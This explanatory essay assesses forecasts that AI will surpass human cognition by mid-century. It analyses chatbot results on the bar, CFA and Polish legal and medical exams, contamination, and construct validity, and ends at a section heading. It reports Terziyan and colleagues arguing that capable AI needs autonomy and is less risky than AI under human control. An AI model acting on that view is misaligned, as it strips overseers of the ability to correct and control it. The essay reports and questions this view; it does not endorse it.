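# Will AI surpass human cognitive performance by mid-century, and is human cognition keeping pace?

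## The argument and its premises

The forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human cognitive performance by about 2050 is based on chatbots' scores in professional exams, decades of growth in computing, and the record of human test scores. Cognitive performance means how well a person or system does tasks that need knowledge, reasoning, memory or learning. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians and computer scientists have predicted that machines would outdo people at such tasks. The exam results, which date from the 2020s, put that prediction in terms that anyone who has sat an exam can understand.

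The systems in question are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot is an LLM that its developer has adapted to converse; OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with one another or with people. A professional exam is a test that people must pass to enter or advance in an occupation, such as the bar exam for lawyers, the US medical licensing exam or the CFA exams for financial analysts. Researchers who give such an exam to a chatbot are using it as a benchmark, and much depends on whether it still measures what it measures in people.

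### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Chatbots went from failing professional exams to passing them within a few years.
2. Exam scores indicate general capability, an ability that carries over to many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.
3. The growth will continue long enough for AI to surpass people across cognitive work by about 2050.
4. Human cognitive performance is rising slowly, not at all, or falling.
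5. AI will therefore displace human judgement.

Anyone can check the claim about exam results against published scores. The link from exam scores to general capability is harder to check, because it depends on what the exams measure. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't test, and the argument depends on the same being true of a chatbot. The claim about 2050 extrapolates a few years of results over roughly 25 years. The claim about human performance can also be checked against existing records, though people disagree about which records to use.

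The last step needs a further premise, that whoever performs better on cognitive tasks ends up making the decisions. That premise could be false. A hospital may keep a doctor in charge even if an AI would score higher on a test, because someone has to answer for the outcome. People also sometimes hand decisions to a tool that is no better than they are.

### A modern version

Vagan Terziyan, a computer scientist at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, and three co-authors have published a full version of the case in *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?* They ask whether people will become obsolete in industrial decision-making. According to Terziyan's *Best Papers Video Presentations*, they submitted the article in 2025 and *Procedia Computer Science* published it in 2026. He lists it there under a more definite heading, "Showing how autonomous AI will destroy human industry".

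Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues (2025) state their article's assumptions in its *Supplementary Material*. They assume that AI's cognitive performance increasingly outstrips the growth of human skill, and that people who rely on AI often do so at the expense of their own abilities, at work and in education. They also hold that highly capable AI needs autonomy, both to improve itself and to keep authoritarian regimes from misusing it. They warn that an autonomous AI on which people depend may not guide industry by human values. The assumption about autonomy is absent from the common argument and makes the thesis more radical, because Terziyan and colleagues consider well-structured autonomous AI less risky than AI under short-sighted human control.

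The argument uses exam results as evidence that AI capability is growing exponentially. Of the twelve sources cited for this claim, three report exam results: OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a meta-analysis of medical licensing exams and a study of the Japanese medical exams. Two more describe scaling laws, four track the computing power or money that goes into training, and three concern prices, adoption and market size. Only the three exam sources measure how well AI does on tests that people also take, while most of the others measure what goes into the systems or how widely firms use them.

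The scaling laws give weaker support than they seem to. They relate a model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts text that it has not seen, to quantities such as the computing power C that went into training. For computing power the form is

L ∝ C^(−α)

so that every tenfold increase in C lowers the loss by the same percentage. With α at 0.05, to take an illustrative value, that percentage is about 11. If computing power grows exponentially, the loss shrinks by a steady fraction each year. That is regular progress, and engineers can plan by it, but it is not exponential growth in ability. Nothing in the formula converts a lower loss into a bar exam score, let alone into competence at running a factory.

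Terziyan and colleagues draw their trends as curves in two panels. In the left panel, people keep control of a restricted AI and human ability rises slowly, perhaps too slowly for the problems that industry faces. In the right panel, AI has full autonomy and grows into a collective superintelligence while human ability declines. They describe the figure as "a conceptual distillation" of dozens of studies, rather than the result of regression or simulation.

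The slopes of the curves reflect the authors' judgement about the direction of each trend, so a reader cannot take a rate or a crossing point from them. The text of the supplement gives no year in which AI passes people. Because the curves are a distillation, readers also cannot check them the way they could check a regression or a simulation. A regression gives a slope with a margin of error, which later data can contradict, and a critic can change a simulation's assumptions and see how the results change. The underlying studies also use units that do not combine (exam percentiles, training compute, detection rates in colonoscopy, an index of economic uncertainty), so nobody could fit the lines jointly without first inventing a common scale.

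The human curves have the weakest support. The authors cite the same table of studies for both the slow rise and the decline, and those studies cover people who rely on AI tools in a laboratory, a clinic or a classroom. None compares life under a restricted AI with life under an autonomous one, which nobody has yet experienced. The authors infer the difference by reasoning that people who control an AI must at least keep the skill of instructing it. They also describe the two curves as slower and faster degradation, which is hard to reconcile with the left-hand curve going up.

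Terziyan and colleagues vary in how much they claim. They grant that the mechanisms they cite "do not prove inevitable human cognitive decline" and that only long-term observation can settle the matter, but elsewhere they write of "overwhelming evidence demanding a framework". The cautious wording fits their material better. The figure shows their concerns, and any support for it comes from the separate studies, which a reader would have to judge individually.

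One part of the argument does not depend on the curves. It is based on research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. If people defer to systems that err, those systems can displace human judgement even if AI has not surpassed anyone.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, also contrast fast-growing machine capabilities with stagnating human test scores, but they point out that the reported declines in IQ scores in several developed countries began before AI tools were widely used. Step 4 could therefore mean either that AI erodes human ability or that human ability had already levelled off for other reasons, and evidence for one of these claims lends little support to the other.

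### Where the idea comes from

The idea that machines will leave people behind and the mid-century date are both much older than the exam results. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that a thinking machine would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) places this remark near the start of his timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, turned the idea into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the central passage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine,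 which could design a better one still. Good concludes that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane omit this condition when they restate the passage, although it bears directly on whether AI displaces human judgement or serves it. Good's argument also has a gap, because he compares the machine with any single person, but large engineering organisations design computers. A machine could outperform every individual designer and still fall short of a company of them, at least until many copies of it worked together.

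Good's reasoning does not depend on a date, though he gave one. SuperintelligenceRecord, an anonymous website that logs AI predictions, quotes him as saying that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

Later writers, including Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005, called the same prospect the technological singularity (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The roboticist Hans Moravec used trends in computer hardware to forecast a date. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, whose output resembles that of robot vision programs. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, which comes to 1,000 million instructions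 per second (1,000 MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing and concluded that home computers would reach that figure before 2030.

The estimate concerns hardware, so to reach a conclusion about intelligence Moravec also had to claim that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do. Robin Hanson asked what mechanism would link the two in the peer commentary on the paper, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He observed that if progress followed the speed of the median researcher's computer, one could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

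Moravec's own dates had moved by then. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in 1974 he thought a trillion operations per second would be enough, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could achieve this in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer of the required power in about 20 years, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he raised the requirement to ten trillion operations per second and expected a $10,000 computer to meet it in 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 100 trillion, in a $1,000 machine by about 2030. Part of the delay came from his giving up on a crash programme, but his estimate of the brain's computing power, on which the whole extrapolation rested, also grew a hundredfold.

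Moravec also pictured a "landscape of human competence" being flooded by rising water, which represents computer performance. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, just before 2050. An exam that mainly rewards recall lies low on this map, however prestigious the profession it serves, so passing it is little evidence that a machine can do the tasks higher up.

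In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also argued partly from hardware, using estimates of the brain's processing power to make a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. According to El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, his 2014 book cites a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. That range is one source of the mid-century date in the present argument.

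### "Surpass" and "keep pace"

These authors do not all have the same human being in mind. To surpass people can mean to do better than any of the following:

- the average adult, who would fail most professional exams without years of study;
- the typical professional, with whom a licensing exam invites comparison;
- the best expert, which is Good's standard, since he wrote of any man "however clever";
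- an organised group of experts, such as a hospital department, an engineering firm or a scientific field.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) go further than any of these, describing systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". A pass mark in a licensing exam is evidence of how AI compares with the average adult and, with reservations, with the typical professional. It is not direct evidence of how AI compares with the best experts or with groups, although step 3 is about cognitive work in general, much of which happens in groups.

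"Keeping pace" is just as loose. It can mean that people stay level with AI, that they improve at the same rate, or that they remain able to supervise it by noticing and correcting its mistakes. People can be ahead of AI in level but behind in rate. Suppose one scale could measure both, with people at 80 points and gaining one a year, and AI at 40 and gaining ten. AI would overtake people after about 4.4 years, or after about 3.6 if people lost a point a year instead. When AI improves that fast, a slow human decline means AI overtakes people less than a year sooner, though the decline could matter much more for supervision.

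Different senses of "surpass" and "keep pace" can lead to different answers. Suppose a tax practice puts 100 client questions to a chatbot, which answers 90 correctly. The typical tax lawyer gets 80 right, the best specialist 93, and the practice as a whole, whose members look things up and check one another, 97. The chatbot has surpassed the typical lawyer but not the best specialist or the group. The typical lawyer has not kept pace in level, and if her score stays the same while the chatbot's rises, she has not kept pace in rate either.

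Suppose she now checks the chatbot's answers against the tax code, corrects eight of the ten wrong ones and leaves the right ones unchanged. Together they score 98, which is better than the whole practice managed, although she scores ten points below the chatbot on her own. She can still supervise it, and the practice has good reason to keep using her judgement. If she has lost the habit of checking and corrects only one of the ten, the pair scores 91, one point more than the chatbot alone.

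## What chatbots scored on professional exams

Step 1 of the argument, that chatbots went from failing professional exams to passing them within a few years, is broadly right. How well they passed is harder to establish, because the results depend on where the questions came from, how the researchers worded their instructions, who marked the essays and which people they compared the chatbot with. Published estimates of GPT-4's percentile on the US bar exam, the best-known result, range from the 45th to the 90th, although they are based on nearly the same number of points.

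### How a chatbot takes an exam

Examining bodies keep current exams secret, so researchers mostly use released questions and mock exams. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) used essay questions from the July 2022 bar exam, which state bars had put online, and multiple-choice questions from an official practice exam. Old questions, or close copies of them, may have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Katz and colleagues had OpenAI check for this, and it found no sign of the questions in the training data.

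A program then sends the questions to the model one at a time, each with an instruction (the prompt), and records the replies. The prompt contains no worked examples in a zero-shot test and several in a few-shot test. In chain-of-thought prompting, researchers ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Many models also have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly they choose each word. This randomness means the same question can get different answers, so careful researchers run the exam several times and report the average.

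Headline figures aren't always averages. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 50.3% on the multiple-choice section, but that was with the best prompt and settings tried. The comparable averages were between 42% and 46%.

The prompt can change a score substantially. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) gave GPT-4 the same multiple-choice questions with two different prompts. It got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt described the exam, set out the answer format and included sample questions with explained answers. He estimated that these scores were at the 48th and 82nd percentiles of people who passed. Changing the temperature had no significant effect.

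It isn't clear which prompt is the fairer test. Most human candidates spend weeks or months preparing for the exam, so including sample questions in the prompt arguably gives the model only what they already have. But a member of the public who types in a legal question doesn't include sample questions.

A program can mark multiple-choice answers against a key, but essays and other open-ended answers need a judge. Researchers have used lawyers from their own team, another language model and, in one case, the official examiners. For the open-ended half of the bar exam, Katz and colleagues adapted a method that some of them had developed on the accountants' CPA exam, which includes simulated work tasks.

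The last stage is to convert raw marks to a common scale, as examiners do. The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), used in many US states, takes 12 hours over two days and is worth up to 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. In Martínez's tests, GPT-4 got about 151 of the 200 questions right. He multiplied this by 190/200 to get about 144, then used a conversion chart to find the scaled score, 158.

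A total score of 266 is enough to pass the exam in New York, and 270 is enough in the great majority of states that use it. The total therefore shows whether a chatbot passed. A percentile is harder to interpret because it is the percentage of a reference group who scored lower, and that group can be everyone who sat the exam, only first-time takers, or only those who passed.

### The bar exam

OpenAI's models improved quickly on the multiple-choice half. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Katz and colleagues measured 34.2% for a version of GPT-3, 45.1% for GPT-3.5, 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT and 75.7% for GPT-4. Human candidates averaged 68.0%. After the GPT-3.5 test, Katz predicted that a language model could well pass this part within 18 months, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*. He and his co-authors announced GPT-4's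 pass about three months later, on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched the model.

GPT-4's scores were uneven across subjects. It got 88.1% right in contract law, where the human average was 70%, and 85.2% in the law of evidence, against 65%. It scored below the human average in constitutional law and in torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), where it got 64.9% against 71%. When asked to rank the answer choices, it put the right answer last in about 15% of the torts questions. It averaged 4.2 marks out of 6 on the essays and practical tasks, which brought its total to about 297 points, compared with the 298 that OpenAI reported.

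OpenAI also announced that this score put GPT-4 "around the top 10% of test takers". Martínez found that OpenAI's technical report explains how the company calculated percentiles for most other exams but not for this one. The figure most likely comes from a footnote in the draft by Katz and colleagues, who wrote that the score was near the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the UBE, publishes no such chart. Illinois used to publish one for its own, similar exam, and a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on its chart for February 2019.

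The bar exam takes place in July and February, and February is when many people who failed in July try again. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The typical candidate is correspondingly weaker: on the Illinois charts that Martínez used, the median was about 282 points in July and 264 in February. Comparing GPT-4 with February candidates therefore flatters it. He worked out its position against four groups:

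| Reference group | Whole exam (298 points) | Multiple choice (158) | Essays and practical tasks (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February and July rows come from the Illinois charts. For the other two rows he had to estimate the distribution of scores, and anyone with a table of the normal distribution can follow the calculation. He assumes that first-timers' scores form a bell curve, which a mean and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) describe completely. The NCBE gives first-timers' mean on the multiple-choice half as 143.8. Since examiners scale the essays to have about the same mean, he doubles this to 287.6 for the whole exam. The SD isn't public, so he infers it from the share of people who fail:

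SD = (cutoff score − mean) / z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the failing share of candidates lies. He used pass rates from New York, where the cutoff is 266. Martínez gives neither the failure rate nor the resulting SD, but a failure rate of about 27% fits his tables. For 27%, z is about −0.61, so

SD = (266 − 287.6) / (−0.61) ≈ 35

GPT-4 scored 298 points, 10.4 above the mean. The standard deviation is 35 points, so its score is about 0.30 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, that is about the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers.

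To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, he removes everyone who scored below 270. That cutoff is 17.6 points, or 0.50 SDs, below the mean, so it removes about 31% of first-timers and leaves 69%. Another 62 − 31 = 31% of first-timers passed with fewer than 298 points, which is 31/69, or 45%, of those who passed.

Martínez gives this figure as the 48th percentile in the abstract and discussion of the published article, but as the 45th in the results section. The calculation supports the 45th. In his table, a score of 300 is at the 48th percentile, so the higher figure may come from rounding 298 up to 300.

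The method combines a national mean with a pass rate from a single state, which is a weakness. However, the results don't depend much on the standard deviation (SD), and no plausible SD puts GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. With an SD of 32, GPT-4 would be at the 63rd percentile of first-timers and the 47th of those who passed. With an SD of 38, it would be at the 61st and the 42nd.

The figure for essays is less certain. Martínez got the 15th percentile by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the essay half, as though they had all failed the exam. Some of them will have passed because of their multiple-choice answers. Including them would raise GPT-4's rank somewhat, though hardly to the middle of the group.

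GPT-4's essay score is also open to question. In a real bar exam, trained graders follow a detailed guide for each question, don't know whose work they are reading, and first mark 30 practice essays to check that they agree with one another. In the study by Katz and colleagues, lawyers on the research team compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland. Nobody outside the examining board knows what scores those answers received. Independent lawyers then marked blinded samples and gave them the same scores as the team or higher. This is a useful check on bias, but neither group had an official guide.

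OpenAI's other results give some reason to doubt GPT-4's bar essay scores. On three exams that involve writing (two Advanced Placement English exams and the writing section of the GRE, the graduate admissions test), GPT-4 ranked no higher than GPT-3.5 and well below the 90th percentile. If its bar essays were scored nine points too high, its correct rank among first-time takers on that half of the exam would be the 24th percentile instead of the 42nd. GPT-4 still appears to have passed the bar exam, because its total score was 28 points above the cutoff of 270.

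Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the 90th percentile conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason addresses the objection about February. The July chart that Martínez used dates from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. Discarding high essay scores might make the score of 298 too low, but it doesn't affect which candidates to compare it with. Turner reports in *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* that when Live Science asked OpenAI about the dispute, a spokesperson pointed to the appendix of the technical report. The relevant line names the collaborators who ran the exam but doesn't explain the percentile.

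Martínez has the stronger argument, at least about the whole exam. The natural comparison is with first-timers for a claim about people who take the bar exam, and with people who passed for a claim about lawyers. February candidates aren't a good comparison for either claim. Even the best of these percentiles means less than it would on an admissions test, because candidates gain little from scoring above the pass mark.

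The correction makes little difference to step 1, because Martínez's method puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time takers and GPT-4, one generation later, still 60 percentile points higher. It matters more for any claim that chatbots had overtaken lawyers by 2023. On this exam, GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of those who qualified, and well below it on the part that most resembles lawyers' work.

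### Medicine and finance

GPT-4 also exceeded the pass mark of the US medical licensing exam, according to 2023 work by Nori and colleagues cited in *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots' competence in economics*. Saying that GPT-4 passed doesn't require a reference group, so this result avoids the kind of dispute that followed the bar exam, but it also doesn't show where GPT-4 would rank among doctors.

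Chatbots have been tested on the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, with results through the end of 2025. Level I has separate multiple-choice questions on basic knowledge. Level II has multiple-choice questions about case descriptions, and about half the Level III questions require a written answer, often about building a portfolio. In tests that began in 2023, ChatGPT failed Levels I and II, while GPT-4 passed Level I but passed Level II only when prompted to reason step by step. By 2024 GPT-4o was passing both levels. In 2025 Shetty and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 could pass Level III.

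In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on all three levels of the exam. They used eight mock exams with 980 questions (540 at Level I, 176 at Level II and 264 at Level III). Most of the newer models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. To pass Level I, a model needed 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic. Level II required 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic. For Level III, the average of the multiple-choice and written scores had to reach 63%.

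With step-by-step prompts, the percentages were as follows. The last column is the average that decides Level III.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written | Level III, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.4 | 48.3 | 52.3 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
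| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 76.9 |
| Grok 4 | 95.9 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0 | 92.0 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |

GPT-4 failed Level III by one point, and every later model passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the best Level I score, 97.6%, and GPT-5 had the best Level II score, 94.3%, both without the step-by-step instruction. The abstract mistakenly attributes the 97.6% to Level II. Asking for explicit reasoning had helped GPT-4 a great deal at the lower levels but made little difference to the newer models there, presumably because they already reason before answering.

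The averages hide poor results on some topics. On the 24 ethics questions at Level II, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each got 11 wrong. With two more mistakes, either would have fallen below the 50% minimum and failed. On the 12 multiple-choice questions at Level III about measuring investment performance, GPT-5 got only three right, one fewer than expected from guessing among three options. Twelve questions are too few to prove much, but Gemini 3.0 Pro did almost as badly, with four right.

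In one ethics case that GPT-5 got wrong, an analyst and his supervisor build a portfolio model in their own time and offer it to their employer, who has no use for it. They then sell it to another firm and tell their employer about the sale. GPT-5 named the right professional standards but concluded that both had broken them because they lacked prior written consent. According to the answer key, neither had done anything wrong. Patel and colleagues attributed the error to applying the rule about consent without weighing what the two had disclosed and when.

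These passes may not fully carry over to the real exam, especially at Level III. The test papers for Levels I and II came from the CFA Institute, which runs the exam, but those for Level III came from AnalystPrep, a test-preparation company whose questions may be simpler. The 63% threshold is an outside estimate of the real pass mark. Patel and colleagues also can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, although they chose recent papers behind a paywall.

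Patel and colleagues' results for older models suggest that the Level III test may have become easier. On the written questions, ChatGPT scored 17.4% in the 2024 study and 44.4% in theirs, while GPT-4o scored 46.2% and 66.7%. They attribute GPT-4o's rise to a different set of mock exams and a more recent version of the model. An easier exam or more generous marking would also raise scores, including those of the newest models.

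The largest doubt about these scores is the marking. Patel and colleagues had o4-mini score the written answers using the case, the question, a model answer and a marking scheme, and no human examiner checked its marks. They warn that automated graders tend to favour long answers and miss subtle errors in logic, and they call the scores an approximation. This affects the most striking score in their table, Gemini 3.0 Pro's 92.0%. The model scored 86.6% without the step-by-step instruction, and the extra points could reflect better reasoning or just longer answers.

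### An exam the models failed

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, on the 2025 exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The Chamber (also known in English as the National Board of Appeal) hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience in the field. They take a 50-question test of legal knowledge and then have two hours to write a judgment in a fictional case. The models attempted both parts, and official examiners marked their written work.

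Their design avoids several problems of the other studies. The models took the exam just after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits and with one attempt each. The researchers hadn't seen the questions and didn't correct the answers, and the jury of the real exam marked the judgments. The models did have one advantage, because a search system supplied them with statutes and earlier rulings, while the human candidates worked from memory.

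On the knowledge test, GPT-4.1 scored 74 out of 100 and Bielik 70. Claude scored 40, but limits on how fast the researchers could send it requests left it time to answer only 30 questions, 20 of them correctly. In their conclusion, Karp and colleagues put all three scores between 70 and 74, which doesn't match Claude's 40. They call the scores moderate, while the jury had expected anyone who could consult the law to score more than 90.

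All three models failed the written judgment, which had a pass mark of 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. Each judgment also contained errors so basic that the jury would have disqualified it whatever its score. All three models received zero for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that don't exist or don't apply, and GPT-4.1 based part of its reasoning on a legal problem that wasn't in the case.

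The models could do some parts of a judge's work. In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 was about 98% accurate at extracting formal facts, such as when someone filed an appeal and what fee applied. It also wrote so fluently that the jury at first thought its judgment was sound, and noticed the faults only on closer reading.

Each model wrote a single judgment on a single case, so a different case might have changed the scores. The account of the jury's comments also contradicts itself, because the jury reportedly faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator where the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several where it needed one. None of the three models was among the best performers in the CFA tests, and later systems might well pass. Still, the gap between knowledge questions and written work has also appeared outside Poland. Karp and colleagues report that models passed the 80-question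 multiple-choice section of the Brazilian bar exam but did badly at drafting a court petition, and GPT-4's essays were the weaker half of its US bar exam.

Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the three judgments, using the official criteria and a correct analysis of the case. It gave GPT-4.1 88 points, Claude 90 and Bielik 85, which is 51 to 77 points higher than the jury's marks. Bielik's judgment, which the jury considered close to worthless, came within five points of the other two. GPT-4o gave each model 28 out of 30 for the use of legal provisions, where the jury had given zero.

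The same problem could affect the CFA results, because o4-mini marked the written answers there in much the same way. Gemini 3.0 Pro would still pass Level III if its true written score were 46% instead of 92%, because its multiple-choice score is high enough to compensate. GPT-5 would fail if its written score were inflated by about 21 points. If the inflation were as large as in the Polish case, every model in the table would fail. It was probably smaller, because CFA answers are shorter than a court judgment and the marking scheme allots points to specific items, but only human examiners could determine how much smaller. The passes at Levels I and II don't depend on a grader's judgement, because every question there has an answer key.

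## What an exam score measures in a person and in a machine

Step 2 of the argument, that exam scores indicate general capability, is roughly true of people, which is why professions hold exams. The bar exam covers only a few of the problems candidates will meet in their careers. Examiners can accept such a small sample because a candidate who can say when a contract is void has usually spent years reading, arguing and writing about cases, and has learned a great deal that the exam leaves out. She could in theory have memorised thousands of possible answers and learned nothing else, but that would be harder than learning the subject.

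Psychologists call this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test targets. To check it, researchers can ask whether the questions cover all the important parts of a subject, whether scores correlate more strongly with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different abilities, and whether scores predict later performance. The last of these, predictive validity, matters most for step 2.

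Evidence about what a test score measures applies only to a particular population. The SAT, which US colleges use for admissions, was designed for older teenagers and would reveal little about a six-year-old. A chatbot differs far more from the people the bar exam was designed for than a six-year-old does from an older teenager.

### From a score to an ability

The usual way to connect scores with abilities is the latent factor model. "Latent" means that nobody can observe the ability directly. In its simplest form the model is

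score = loading × ability + error

The loading is how much the score rises with ability. The error covers whatever is peculiar to the question, such as confusing wording, or to the day, such as the candidate being tired. Psychologists can't separate ability from error using one answer. Over many questions, the errors tend to cancel, and answers to questions that draw on the same ability correlate. Psychologists estimate the loadings from those correlations, using answers from a sample of the people who will take the test.

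Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, add a constant for each question:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on question i, ξ is ability, λᵢ is the loading, εᵢ is the error, and αᵢ is the score to expect from someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. To compare two groups by their scores, one needs measurement invariance, which the psychometrician William Meredith defined in 1993:

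F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the probability distribution of the answers, y is a level of ability and g is a group. The equation means that once you know a test-taker's ability, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their answers. A person and a chatbot of equal ability must have the same chance of giving each answer to each question. The groups needn't be equally able. But if αᵢ is higher for one group, its members score higher than equally able members of the other, and if λᵢ differs, an extra mark reflects a larger difference in ability in one group than in the other.

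An invented example shows what goes wrong without invariance. Suppose that, ignoring error terms, human tax advisers' percentage score in a licensing exam is 50 + 10 × ability, and the percentage of real client files they handle correctly is 45 + 10 × ability. A candidate and a chatbot both score 80% in the exam. The chatbot has read nearly every tax textbook and past exam paper, which might add 20 marks to its score at any level of ability. Or it might lose 10 marks because it keeps giving answers in the wrong format.

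| Test-taker | Exam score | Formula for exam score | Implied ability | Client files handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 80% | 50 + 10 × ability | 3 | 75% |
| Chatbot with a 20-mark head start | 80% | 70 + 10 × ability | 1 | 55% |
| Chatbot that loses 10 marks to format | 80% | 40 + 10 × ability | 4 | 85% |

The human formula would predict 75% for the chatbot, which could be too high or too low. Even the last column is correct only if client work depends on ability in chatbots as it does in people, which may be false. The only way to find the chatbots' own formulas is to give a range of chatbots both the exam and the client files. Until someone does that, a score of 80% on 100 questions supports the narrower conclusion that the chatbot would get between about 72% and 88% on another paper drawn from the same pool.

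### Had the models seen the questions?

The most obvious head start is contamination, which means that the test questions were in the model's training data. The best-known evidence for it concerns programming. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses GPT-4's results on Codeforces, a website that hosts coding contests. Horace He had found that GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest, although it had no internet access.

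A drop that sudden, at that date, is hard to explain except by memorisation. Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't sort the professional exams by date, so their case there was weaker. They pointed out that OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching the training data for exact matches to three random 50-character strings from each question. That check would have missed a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers.

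They thought the bar exam was probably an exception, and they were at least partly right, since the essay questions Katz and colleagues used date from ten months after the training data ended. Results from later exams also suggest that contamination isn't the main explanation for the passes. The Polish exam Karp and colleagues used was new to the models, and with help from a search system, two of the three still scored at least 70% on its knowledge test.

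*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka et al., 2026) tested six models for signs that they had already seen questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 final exams for Polish doctors and dentists. If the models had memorised the older exams, the estimates of exposure should have been much lower for 2026, but they weren't. For Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, the estimates were about 18% for 2015, 19% for 2020 and 14% to 18% for 2026. Because that model was released before the 2026 exam was written, its 2026 figure is probably a false positive, and the older ones may be too. The method also detects only exposure to questions, not to their answers.

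Narayanan and Kapoor regard memorisation as a matter of degree. Even if a model has never seen a particular exam question, having read thousands of others may let it answer with only shallow reasoning, because two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a client's problem. Human candidates practise on old papers too, but none can read all of them. Searching for matching text can't measure this advantage, so researchers would have to compare the models' exam scores with their performance on work that doesn't look like an exam.

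### Changing the form of the question

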